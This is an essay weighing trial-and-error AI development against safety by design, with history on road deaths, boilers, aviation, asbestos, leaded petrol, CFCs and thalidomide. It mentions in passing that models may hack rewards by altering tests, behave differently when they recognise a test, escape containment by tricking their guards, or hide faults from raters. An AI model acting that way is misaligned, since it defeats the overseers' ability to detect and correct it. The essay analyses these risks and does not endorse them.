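# Trial and error or safety by design: whether ad-hoc development of AI should be expected to end in disaster

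## What exactly is in dispute?

Trial-and-error development means building a system without a full theory of its safety, observing its faults and correcting them in the next version. Most engineering has worked this way. Boilers burst, cars crashed and drugs had side effects before their makers learned how to prevent the worst harms. Safety by design, or safety *ab initio* ("from the beginning"), makes safety a requirement that shapes a system before anyone builds it. Companies today develop artificial intelligence mainly by trial and error. Some observers expect this to work out as it did with earlier technologies, while others expect it to end in a disaster that nobody will be able to correct.

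Three claims run through the argument, and people tend to accept or reject them as a bundle:

- (A) Technologies usually do their major harm after mass application, the stage at which they are in wide everyday use, so early tinkering with AI is unlikely to be disastrous.
- (B) AI has a possible failure of civilisation-wide scale, which would leave nobody able to learn from it.
- (C) Safety must therefore be designed in from the start.

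Claim A is an inference from history. The historical record can confirm or refute the general part, which is about when past technologies did their harm. Applying it to AI also requires assuming that an AI system still in the laboratory is like an early motor car, in that few people come near it and a fault in it stays small. Claim A is also only about what usually happens, so someone can accept it and still think AI might be an exception.

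The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) is a well-known statement of Claim B. It defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom granted that trial and error had shaped how people cope with car accidents, epidemics, Chernobyl and the world wars, all of which left survivors who could learn from them. With existential risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." A failure is irrecoverable in this sense if those affected can no longer correct the mistake or try again. A critical try is an attempt whose failure would be irrecoverable.

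A failure can be enormous and still be recoverable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and it includes the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as an example. It reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity could never regain its full potential. So evidence that AI could do enormous damage is not yet evidence for claim B, which also requires that any survivors could not put things right. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) denies that this could happen, arguing that humans are not powerful enough to make something that would annihilate everyone and are strong enough to recover from their design errors. The critic is extrapolating from past errors, and whether AI resembles them is the point in dispute.

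### Wiener's warning and Yudkowsky's answer

The worry predates today's AI systems. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that people will always be able to intervene in the machines they make. One of his examples was a checkers program that chose its moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, calculated which weights would have corresponded best to won games, and continued with those. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had written the learning procedure but no longer had an effective understanding of how the program played.

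Wiener's main concern was time. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps long after it had finished its task. To correct a machine, people need a way to change its course and must learn early enough that the course needs changing. An off switch is little use if the operator finds out too late when to press it. Wiener compared the lack of timely information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because he has no sense of where his limbs are.

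Wiener also came close to claim B when he imagined a learning machine in charge of the button in a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that understanding of a machine must keep pace with its performance, and that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt "had better be quite sure" of the purpose they have put into it, but he did not explain how they could become sure.

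Four decades later, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe an AI whose structure would lead it to benefit people and not harm them. Like a bridge engineer who plans for ten times the expected traffic, he argued, the designer should assume that a self-improving AI could go from modest ability to far beyond the human level in weeks or hours, that it could probably hide its thinking, and that it would not need human cooperation. He also thought an extremely fast rise was the most likely course, so assuming one was more than a safety margin. On those assumptions, the standard is "Get it right the first time", by which he meant zero nonrecoverable errors.

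The word "nonrecoverable" matters there because Yudkowsky took programmer error to be nearly certain and wanted an architecture that could recover from its programmers' mistakes, including mistakes about what counts as friendly. Even this early case for safety by design did not require programmers to avoid every error, provided that the design allowed errors to be corrected.

### How developers make a frontier model

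Yudkowsky had in mind programmers who would lay out an AI's goal system. Developers make today's frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence, in a way that doesn't involve anyone laying out a goal system.

Such a model is a very large neural network, a long series of arithmetical operations whose results depend on many billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and have it predict each next fragment from the ones before. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the fragment that came next. The error is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the right fragment, and about 4.6 when it gave that fragment a probability of one in a hundred. A training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error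 smaller, so no person decides what any single weight should be. After trillions of predictions the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

Developers then train the model further on a narrower target. They show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more probable. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. This training turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent, an AI system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, such as running code or using websites. It also makes possible reward hacking, which is getting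 a high score by means that defeat the purpose of the task, as Wiener's war-game machine would have done. For example, a model might alter the tests instead of repairing the code.

Developers then test the model, sometimes with outside evaluators. They measure its abilities, look for dangerous ones and try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff commonly use the model inside the company next, and an agent may already have access to real computers and data at that stage. Developers then release the model, often to a limited group first. Iterative deployment, an organised form of trial and error, is the policy of releasing AI systems in steps of rising capability and using what developers learn from each to make the next one safer. Mass application begins only with wide release, so the "early tinkering" of claim A has to cover everything before it: training, testing and internal use.

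No one ever writes a specification that determines the model's behaviour. Developers write down how they want a model to behave, and some train models on these documents, but the model may not behave as described. A structural engineer can calculate from the drawings what load a beam will bear, whereas a developer who wants to know how a model will handle an unusual request mostly has to make the request and see. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but not enough to predict its behaviour from that alone.

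Looking has its limits too. The conditions of training and testing may differ from the conditions of use, a difference known as distribution shift, and good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence about the world when the gap is wide. Some models can tell a test from real use, and this ability, evaluation awareness, can change how they behave. Both make it harder to find misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. (Misuse is a separate matter: there a person turns a system to harmful ends, and the system may be working exactly as its developers planned.)

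A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) guessed that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", an architecture very different from one that people would build from the ground up with safety in mind. Machine learning did turn out to be the quick route, so on a strict reading of claim C, companies might have to build something other than what they now know how to build.

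### Why B can be true without C

If some step in AI development really could fail irrecoverably, nobody should take it without strong evidence that it will not fail. That evidence could come from theory, experiments on weaker systems, tests in confinement or a record of use where failures stay small, rather than from the system's original design. Claim B establishes that strong evidence is needed before the step, but not where it must come from.

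Bostrom's own remedy was foresight and "decisive preventive action", which could equally mean not taking a step. His example of the first man-made existential risk is the first atomic explosion, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have. The bomb's builders needed a calculation they could trust beforehand, and they would have needed the same calculation for a bomb of a different design.

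A fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must combine to produce an accident, allows a more exact version of the point. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a disaster caused by superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario it arises from a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself. They joined six conditions with a logical AND:

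- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The disaster needs all six, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. Claim C is usually about the AI's goals, but a review board that stopped a risky project, or containment that held, would also prevent the disaster. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree, so it gives no assurance that these other measures would work, and they list several ways a superintelligence might escape containment, such as tricking its guards. Still, the tree's logic is enough to show that C needs a premise that B does not supply.

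That premise could be about speed. Barrett and Baum distinguish a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself too fast for people to intervene, from a soft takeoff, in which people have time to intervene. They argue that the design of the seed AI is especially important if a hard takeoff is more likely, because nobody can adjust the AI once takeoff begins. In a soft takeoff, trainers might steer it towards safety as it grows. This is Wiener's point about time scales, so two people who fully agree about claim B can disagree about claim C because they expect different speeds.

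Another candidate is what advanced systems do by default. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain tendencies, such as improving itself, unless its designers explicitly counteract them. If he is right, even a system with harmless goals could do harm, and a developer who takes no special care should expect trouble. That is a good reason to counteract the tendencies before a critical try, but a developer might still discover them and learn how to remove them by experimenting on weaker models.

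Some people do hold the mixed position, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In a 2010 essay carried by IEET, he called the Singularity Institute's view the "Scary Idea": that progress towards advanced general AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that advanced AI brought significant risks but rejected the demand for proof of safety.

### What "designed in" can mean

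People mean several things by safety "designed in", and mathematical proof is the most demanding of them. Barrett and Baum describe a school of thought on which developers should build safety measures into a seed AI and prove, before launch, that the measures are correct. Developers might prove, for example, that the AI's goals will stay the same through every round of self-improvement. Such a proof would raise confidence in the AI's safety without making it certain. As Goertzel observed, a proof applies to a real machine only under assumptions about the machine and the world, and people have to judge those assumptions by other means.

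Some designs remove the hazard instead of guarding against it. An engineer who replaces a flammable coolant with one that cannot burn no longer has to worry about sparks igniting it. In Bostrom's example from nanotechnology, engineers could prevent microscopic robots from copying themselves without limit by avoiding self-replication altogether. He adds that circumstances may not permit such a design, since nuclear technology could in principle have stopped at peaceful reactors and did not. For AI, *What is Friendly AI?* describes the idea as building a nature that people will have no trouble relating to, instead of piling safeguards and coercions around a nature that pushes against them. Whether anyone can do this, or prove anything useful about a learning system, depends on the particular proposals for safe designs.

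In the loosest meaning, the developer must give evidence that each step is acceptably safe before taking it, whether the step is training a larger model, using it internally or releasing it. This often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Barrett and Baum's review boards would work similarly. Barrett and Baum compare the boards to the United States government's review of risky biomedical research, which helps determine whether a project gets funding and what precautions it must follow. Such a requirement doesn't prescribe a particular architecture, and a developer could try to meet it partly with the results of earlier trial and error.

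Whether claim C follows depends largely on what "designed in" means. If it means that strong evidence must come before any step that could fail irrecoverably, C follows almost directly from B. If it means mathematical proof, or a system with no hazards, one can accept everything Bostrom wrote about irrecoverable failure and still reject C.

Jason Crawford, who writes on the history and philosophy of progress, draws a distinction that helps clarify where the evidence could come from. Operational safety concerns things that are already happening, where people can learn from experience, iterate on solutions and improve the figures over time. Development safety concerns technology that does not exist yet, where people try to reduce harm in advance through theoretical models of the risk or small-scale testing. A drug company that gives a new compound to a few dozen volunteers is practicing development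 safety by trial and error, at a scale that limits the harm from errors. The same method can work for AI only to the extent that a small trial is informative about the large step that follows, and that the trial itself stays small.

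## Do new technologies do most of their harm after they spread?

The harm a technology does in a year (*H*) is its exposure (*E*), meaning how much people use it, multiplied by the harm per unit of exposure (*r*). A new machine tends to have a high *r*, because its makers have not yet found its faults, and a tiny *E*, because hardly anyone has one. As the machine spreads, *E* rises and *r* falls, and *H* keeps rising as long as *E* grows proportionally faster than *r* shrinks. Claim A is about *H*, so an early machine can be very dangerous to be near and still fit the claim.

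Road deaths in the United States are a well-documented example. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives figures for every year since 1900, including these:

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.6 | 45.33 | 1,174 |
| 1921 | 55 | 24.08 | 13,253 |
| 1950 | 458 | 7.24 | 33,186 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 4.41 | 55,600 |
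| 2014 | 3,026 | 1.08 | 32,744 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 1.19 | 39,254 |

The death rate peaked in 1909, and the yearly total peaked 63 years later, in 1972. Between 1921 and 1972 driving grew about 6.3% a year while the death rate fell about 3.3% a year, so deaths roughly quadrupled. After 1972 driving grew by only 1.9% a year and the rate fell by 2.5%, so deaths fell slowly. The decline has continued. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, puts the 2025 total at 36,640 and the rate at 1.10. The agency estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026*.

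The earliest rates are rough. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 1923 as the first year for which anyone estimated miles driven, and its rate for that year is 18.65, while the government's is 21.02. This roughness is far too small to change the pattern. The government's yearly figures add up to about 4 million road deaths from 1900 to 2024, with fewer than 2% of them before 1921.

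So claim A is right about cars by a wide margin. But the early years contributed few deaths because people drove so little, even though the average mile was about twenty times as deadly in 1921 as in 2024.

### Boilers and aircraft

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, told the history of steam boilers in a 1992 paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built engines that ran on low-pressure steam, between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch. Watt knew that higher pressure would give more power for less money, but he opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. When his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines. These were first widely used on steamboats, and their boilers exploded. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which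 killed 2,562 people.

Steamboat explosions on the western rivers killed more people as travel grew, even though the risk per mile fell. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), a draft paper, combines records of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying its yearly death rates by its yearly mileage gives 88 deaths in 1825–29 and 899 in 1848–52. Over the same period, the risk fell from about 0.20 deaths per million person-miles to 0.11, but travel grew nineteenfold.

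This helps settle an argument between historians. The older account, which Leveson broadly follows, is that private enterprise failed to control the danger until public anger forced Congress to act. Langlois and colleagues reply that boilers had become steadily safer from the start, through better pumps and gauges and thousands of small improvements in the workshop. The public was reacting to the rising number of deaths, even though the death rate, which Langlois and colleagues describe, was falling.

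Regulation made a difference once it became stricter. A federal law of 1838 required inspections but set no standard for them, and it had the boat owner pay the inspector five dollars per inspection. Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect. A second law in 1852 required inspectors to fill each boiler with water every year and test it at one and a half times its working pressure, and it let them license engineers. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with the 0.0095 expected from the earlier trend. Some of that drop may be due to better pumps, which were spreading at about the same time, and the economists had only eight years of data after the law. However, they found no break in the trend when they ran the same test with 1848 or 1850 as the turning point.

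The 1852 law covered only steamboats, and boilers in American factories went on exploding for another half-century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced strict standards, and 383 in the United States. In March of that year an explosion levelled the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers says it began work on a national boiler code in 1911 and published it in 1915, over the objections of some boiler makers and railroad managers. The danger was obvious, but the code came more than a century after Watt's warning. Boilers and pressure vessels killed 127 people in North America over the ten years to about 2001, according to ACHR News, a trade paper.

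Rules came sooner in aviation, partly because the industry wanted them. Its leaders thought large numbers of people would not fly until the government improved safety, and they pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, according to the FAA. The fatal crash rate still stayed high for some time after the first laws, as Congressional Digest's *Aviation Safety* notes. In 1928 and 1929, American aircraft had about one accident for every million miles flown. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, calculates that the same rate today would produce some 7,000 fatal accidents a year. MIT's Arnold Barnett and a colleague found that deaths worldwide fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, MIT News reported.

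The total harm a technology does each year can therefore fall even as its use grows, if its users correct it quickly enough. US airlines flew 1.1 billion miles in 1960 and 499 people died. In 1999 they flew 6.8 billion miles and 12 people died. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics also records 526 deaths in 1985 and one in 1998, so the result of comparing any two years depends partly on luck, but deaths clearly did not rise sixfold as flying did.

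### Harm that stays hidden

When a boiler bursts, everyone can tell what went wrong, but other technologies did harm that looked like ordinary illness or that nobody could see.

| | On sale | Harm first suspected | Peak | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1870s | 1898 | Mesothelioma deaths, 2010s | Dust rules 1931, full ban 1999 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | 1922–25 | Use, around 1970 | Phase-down from the 1970s, road ban 1996 |
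| CFCs (worldwide) | About 1930 | 1974 | Production, late 1980s | Treaty 1987, phase-out by 2010 |
| Thalidomide (West Germany) | 1957 | 1959–61 | Affected births, 1961 | Withdrawal 1961 |

**Asbestos** is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was injuring workers. In 1930 the inspectors Merewether and Price reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they surveyed. Parliament brought in dust controls the next year. The controls covered factories that made asbestos products, but not the builders, shipyard workers and others who handled the products afterwards. By 1960 doctors had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung that typically appears thirty or more years after exposure. Britain recorded 153 deaths from mesothelioma in 1968 and about 2,500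 a year in the 2010s, more than a decade after it banned asbestos completely.

A delay like this makes growth much more dangerous. Suppose use of a product doubles every ten years and its harm takes thirty years to appear. When the first victims fall ill, yearly exposure is already eight times what it was when they breathed in the dust. Even if everyone stops using the product that day, people will keep falling ill for another thirty years.

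**Leaded petrol** had the earliest and strongest warnings. Chemists at General Motors found in 1921 that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Lead was a known poison, and public health scientists objected before the fuel had spread. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. The Surgeon General called a conference, sales stopped for a while, and in 1926 his committee reported that it had no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer experience might reveal slower damage and that the government should keep studying the matter. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

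The damage was the kind the committee had left open. Small amounts of lead lower children's IQ by a few points, too little for a parent or doctor to notice in any one child. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million living Americans had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children, and that exposure was worst among people born between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s. The average American's blood lead fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990 as leaded fuel disappeared. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

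**CFCs**, or chlorofluorocarbons, began as a safety measure. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that were poisonous or flammable, and leaks killed people. Thomas Midgley, who had also found the lead additive, developed a replacement that was neither. At a demonstration in 1930 he breathed in the vapour and blew out a candle with it. CFCs were so stable that nothing near the ground broke them down, which made them harmless in a kitchen. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon gives it up, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy many thousands of them. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

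The 1974 warning that CFCs would destroy ozone was based on a calculation, and nobody had yet observed the loss. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station fell steeply every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later and phased the gases out. The treaty came 13 years after the warning, a faster response than for asbestos or lead, but the gases stay in the air for decades. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment expects the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

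**Thalidomide** was a sedative that the German company Grünenthal put on sale in October 1957 and promoted as exceptionally safe. Two years later, doctors began to report nerve damage in long-term users. The drug did much worse harm to unborn children. About 10,000 were born with missing or shortened limbs and other defects before doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the defects to the drug in 1961. Grünenthal withdrew it within two weeks of hearing from the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz. The harm became visible less than nine months after exposure, and the defects were otherwise so rare that a cluster stood out.

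Many people can be exposed to a product during what its maker calls testing. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it without better evidence, including on the nerve damage. But the American company that hoped to sell it had given some 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors for "trials", and 17 American children were born with defects as a result.

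Hidden harm fits claim A even better than visible harm does, if we consider only when people suffered. Nearly all the victims of lead and asbestos were harmed after the materials came into widespread use. Even the ozone hole, the closest example here to planet-wide harm, was caused by millions of tonnes of gas, far more than a few thousand refrigerators could have released.

### Collingridge's dilemma

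The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Lead in petrol was one of his cases. By the 1970s refiners had built their plants around the additive and car makers had designed engines that needed it, so removing it meant changing both.

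Early decisions about a technology often determine the harm it does later. The dilemma is therefore a problem for the usual argument from claim A, that the early period is a safe time to tinker because the harm comes late. In the first half of the 1920s, General Motors chose lead over alcohol and other ways of stopping engine knock, and most of the children harmed by that choice were born decades later. A count of deaths by year would place the damage in the 1960s and 1970s, but a careful decision in 1925 could have prevented most of it.

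Collingridge's account doesn't fit every case, because people sometimes knew of the danger early, as Watt did with high-pressure steam and public health scientists did with lead. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen such histories. Besides asbestos and CFCs, they include benzene and PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. A Swedish doctor connected benzene with fatal blood disease in tyre workers in 1897. PCBs had made factory workers ill by the 1930s, but governments began to restrict them only in the 1970s. The warnings usually came from people close to the exposure, and the usual response was to wait for proof.

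The agency chose cases in which the warning had turned out to be right, so its collection doesn't show how often early warnings are right. Someone could just as easily fill a report with warnings that came to nothing. The cases do show that ignorance was only part of the problem. In several of them, the information arrived while it was still easy to change course, but the people who could have acted on it had reasons not to.

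Collingridge advised favouring technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and correct, and not becoming dependent on a technology before its mistakes show. That's sensible advice for most things, but it offers little help with a mistake that can't be corrected.

### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

The pattern comes mostly from exposure, so it should hold for any harm that grows in proportion to use, as many harms from AI do. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, a laboratory test with a thousand conversations will probably hurt nobody, but a product with a billion conversations a week will give such advice a thousand times a week. For such harms, the record of cars and aircraft is a reasonable guide, and claim A is probably true.

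To cover other kinds of harm the formula needs another term:

*H* = *E* × *r* + *q* × *L*

Here *q* is the chance of a single catastrophic event in a given year, and *L* is the size of the loss, which doesn't depend on how many copies are in use. For a car, *L* is a bad pile-up, so *q* × *L* hardly matters. For an engineered virus, *L* could be very large, since one escaped sample can infect the world as well as a thousand can. Suppose that *q* is one in ten thousand and *L* is everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The expected loss is then 800,000 lives a year, about twenty times current annual road deaths in the United States, even while *E* is close to zero. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *q* for AI. But a long record of small early totals can be accurate for *E* × *r* and still contain almost no information about *q* × *L*.

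Wide use may still raise *q*, because more copies in more hands mean more chances for something to go wrong, but *q* doesn't start at zero. Nuclear weapons are already an exception to this pattern, since they could do their worst harm without ever being in everyday use. Experiments with them could also go badly wrong, as the Castle Bravo test did in 1954, when the bomb proved far more powerful than its designers had predicted.

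In 1992, Leveson thought software engineers could learn a good deal from the history of boilers. One difference, she noted, was that computers were beginning to control systems that could destroy life on a large scale, where "even a few accidents may be disastrous". She recommended keeping such systems simple, adding complexity slowly, and using safety devices that did not rely on the software.

Speed is another difference, and it affects even the ordinary harms. The United States had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and did not pass 100 million until 1968. Vykhrest (2025) points out in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Roads, laws, brakes and drivers had decades to improve while the number of cars grew. With software, *E* can reach its full size before *r* has had time to fall.

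Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, thinks social media has already shown what happens then. Companies set up formal ways of sharing information about terrorist content only years after the Islamic State had begun posting it. She concludes that AI companies should build safety in from the start because adding it later is "exponentially costlier". She gives no figures, and the cost of late repairs surely varies widely between, say, a recommendation system and a refinery. But her examples do support the narrower claim that fast growth leaves less time to learn.

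An essay in Persuasion, written in reply to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, draws a more hopeful lesson from history. It argues that AI needs clear government standards and practical efforts to reduce unwanted effects "as they emerge", like those that railways, cars, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA got. That is roughly what happened with railways, cars and aircraft, after many deaths. Recombinant DNA doesn't fit the pattern, because biologists acted before anyone had been harmed. They paused some of their experiments in 1974 and agreed on containment rules at Asilomar in 1975 because they were worried about what a single escaped organism might do.

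### The cases that nobody could record

The table also couldn't include an invention that caused an irrecoverable failure everywhere, because nobody would be around to record it. People would therefore find no such failures in the record so far, whether they were impossible or were possible but hadn't happened yet.

The clean record gives only limited reassurance. If twenty major technologies had each carried a 14% chance of ending civilisation, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance that none of them did (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). So by the usual statistical standard, twenty successes rule out only an average risk above 14% per technology. A hundred successes would rule out a risk above 3%, but nobody should want to take even a 3% risk with everyone's life. I have also assumed that AI is typical of the technologies on the list, which is the point in dispute.

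Some philosophers think even that gives the record too much weight. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that observers will tend to underestimate any danger that would have eliminated them. People can only look back on a past they survived, so anyone who looks will find a clean record. Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that survival was never guaranteed, so people who find they have survived have some evidence that the risk was low. Thomas's argument seems stronger to me, but the dispute makes little difference here, because the calculation above already counts survival as full evidence and still leaves room for a large risk.

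Near misses can fill part of the gap, because people survive to study them. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds for its refrigerators, he thought, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to measure. The industry chose chlorine without knowing about the ozone problem, so the correction came in time partly by luck.

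### The poor record of doom

Sceptics can fairly reply that people have long predicted unprecedented disasters and have been wrong every time. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill millions in that decade, but far fewer than he forecast, and food production per person rose. In 2008 some people went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

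This is a good reason to start out doubtful about predictions of human extinction. It's weaker than it looks as a reason to dismiss them outright, because no one would be around to see such a prediction come true. A forecaster who gives something a 5% chance of killing everyone also gives it a 95% chance of not doing so, and shouldn't lose much credit when everyone survives.

Some warnings also turn out wrong because people act on them. In 2009, Newman and colleagues used an atmospheric model to estimate what would have happened if governments had never regulated CFCs and production had kept growing. In the model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Without the treaty, Molina and Rowland's warning would have looked far too mild. Ordinary warnings about health and the environment also have a much better record than prophecies of doom. In the European Environment Agency's second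 *Late lessons* volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four were. Those cases involved chemicals, medicines and food, though, so a person can accept the finding and still think that predictions of extinction belong in a different class.

Physicists answered the fear about the collider by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the machine could produce, not by citing Ehrlich. Because the Earth's survival might reflect survivorship bias, they also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense stars that take the same bombardment and would be more likely to trap any dangerous black hole. Those stars still exist, and astronomers would have been alive to notice if they didn't. Nobody has comparable evidence about advanced AI, because we have no distant worlds to observe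 where it has already been built.

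## When does learning from mistakes make a technology safe?

With no other worlds to observe, people who hope to make AI safe through experience have to gain that experience here. Trial and error has worked for a great many technologies, but it depends on five conditions:

- errors are survivable, so somebody is left to try again;
- errors are visible, so people know that something has gone wrong;
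- errors are traceable, so people can find the cause;
- errors are correctable in time, before the harm grows too large or too hard to undo;
- errors are informative about the next version, so what people learn from one model still applies to its successor.

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, met all five conditions. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators put a complete fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin split from metal fatigue. Engineers could then build stronger cabins, and the lesson applied to every pressurised aircraft. The Comet met the survival condition despite the deaths because that condition concerns whoever has to correct the errors, and the aviation industry survived to do so.

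Learning from mistakes works less well for some other technologies. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse asked why hazardous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite many warnings. They considered trial and error necessary in any complex decision, because planners always start with too much uncertainty to avoid mistakes, but they thought it badly suited to environmental hazards. A trial can cover the whole planet and put billions of people at risk. Some damage is close to permanent, such as a contaminated aquifer that takes centuries to recover. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. American companies were also selling more than sixty thousand chemicals, too many to monitor.

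Causes can be hard to trace even when the harm is obvious. Morone and Woodhouse reported that, by most careful estimates, chemicals at work and in consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused 4 to 10% of American cancer deaths. Tobacco and diet ranked higher, and a doctor usually can't tell from a tumour which of these factors caused it.

Whether people notice an error also depends on what they think to look for. Suppose an engineer designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It runs perfectly in every test, and the plans spread around the world before anybody notices that a few changes turn it into a bomb. Someone had to ask whether the generator could be made into a weapon, because more tests of how well it produces power would not have revealed this.

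Even if trial and error would eventually lead to a solution, it may take more tries than are available.

### Corrections that hide errors

A correction can make errors harder to see. In an example familiar to AI safety researchers, a software executive worried about how often the company's product fails pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase it. Developers soon find that the easiest way to reduce the number is to stop the program from reporting errors. The dashboard looks better every month, but customers have as much trouble as before, and eventually more, because the faults go unnoticed and unrepaired.

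This can happen without dishonesty. A developer might remove a message for an innocent reason, earn a bonus and make similar changes later. Some researchers worry that training AI on human ratings works the same way. Raters mark down the faults they notice, so training removes many of them, but it also favours answers whose faults raters tend to miss. A falling count of known errors could then mean fewer errors or that the remaining ones are harder to find.

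Organisations often reward people for hiding problems. Society has survived this partly because a company that hides too many faults loses its customers and closes, while its staff move to healthier companies. The rest of society survives the company's error, much as aviation survived the Comet crashes. This process offers no protection against an error that the rest of society might not survive.

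Some of these researchers conclude that safety research should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, because companies will repair visible faults anyway to keep their customers. Critics reply that trial and error can partly work, since training on ratings repairs some faults even as it hides others, and that research on today's visible faults may produce methods that help with harder ones later. The critics seem right that the conditions for learning from mistakes can be partly met. But people can discover and repair a hidden fault later if it does only survivable harm, and they cannot do so if its first visible effect is irrecoverable.

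### The case against "trial without error"

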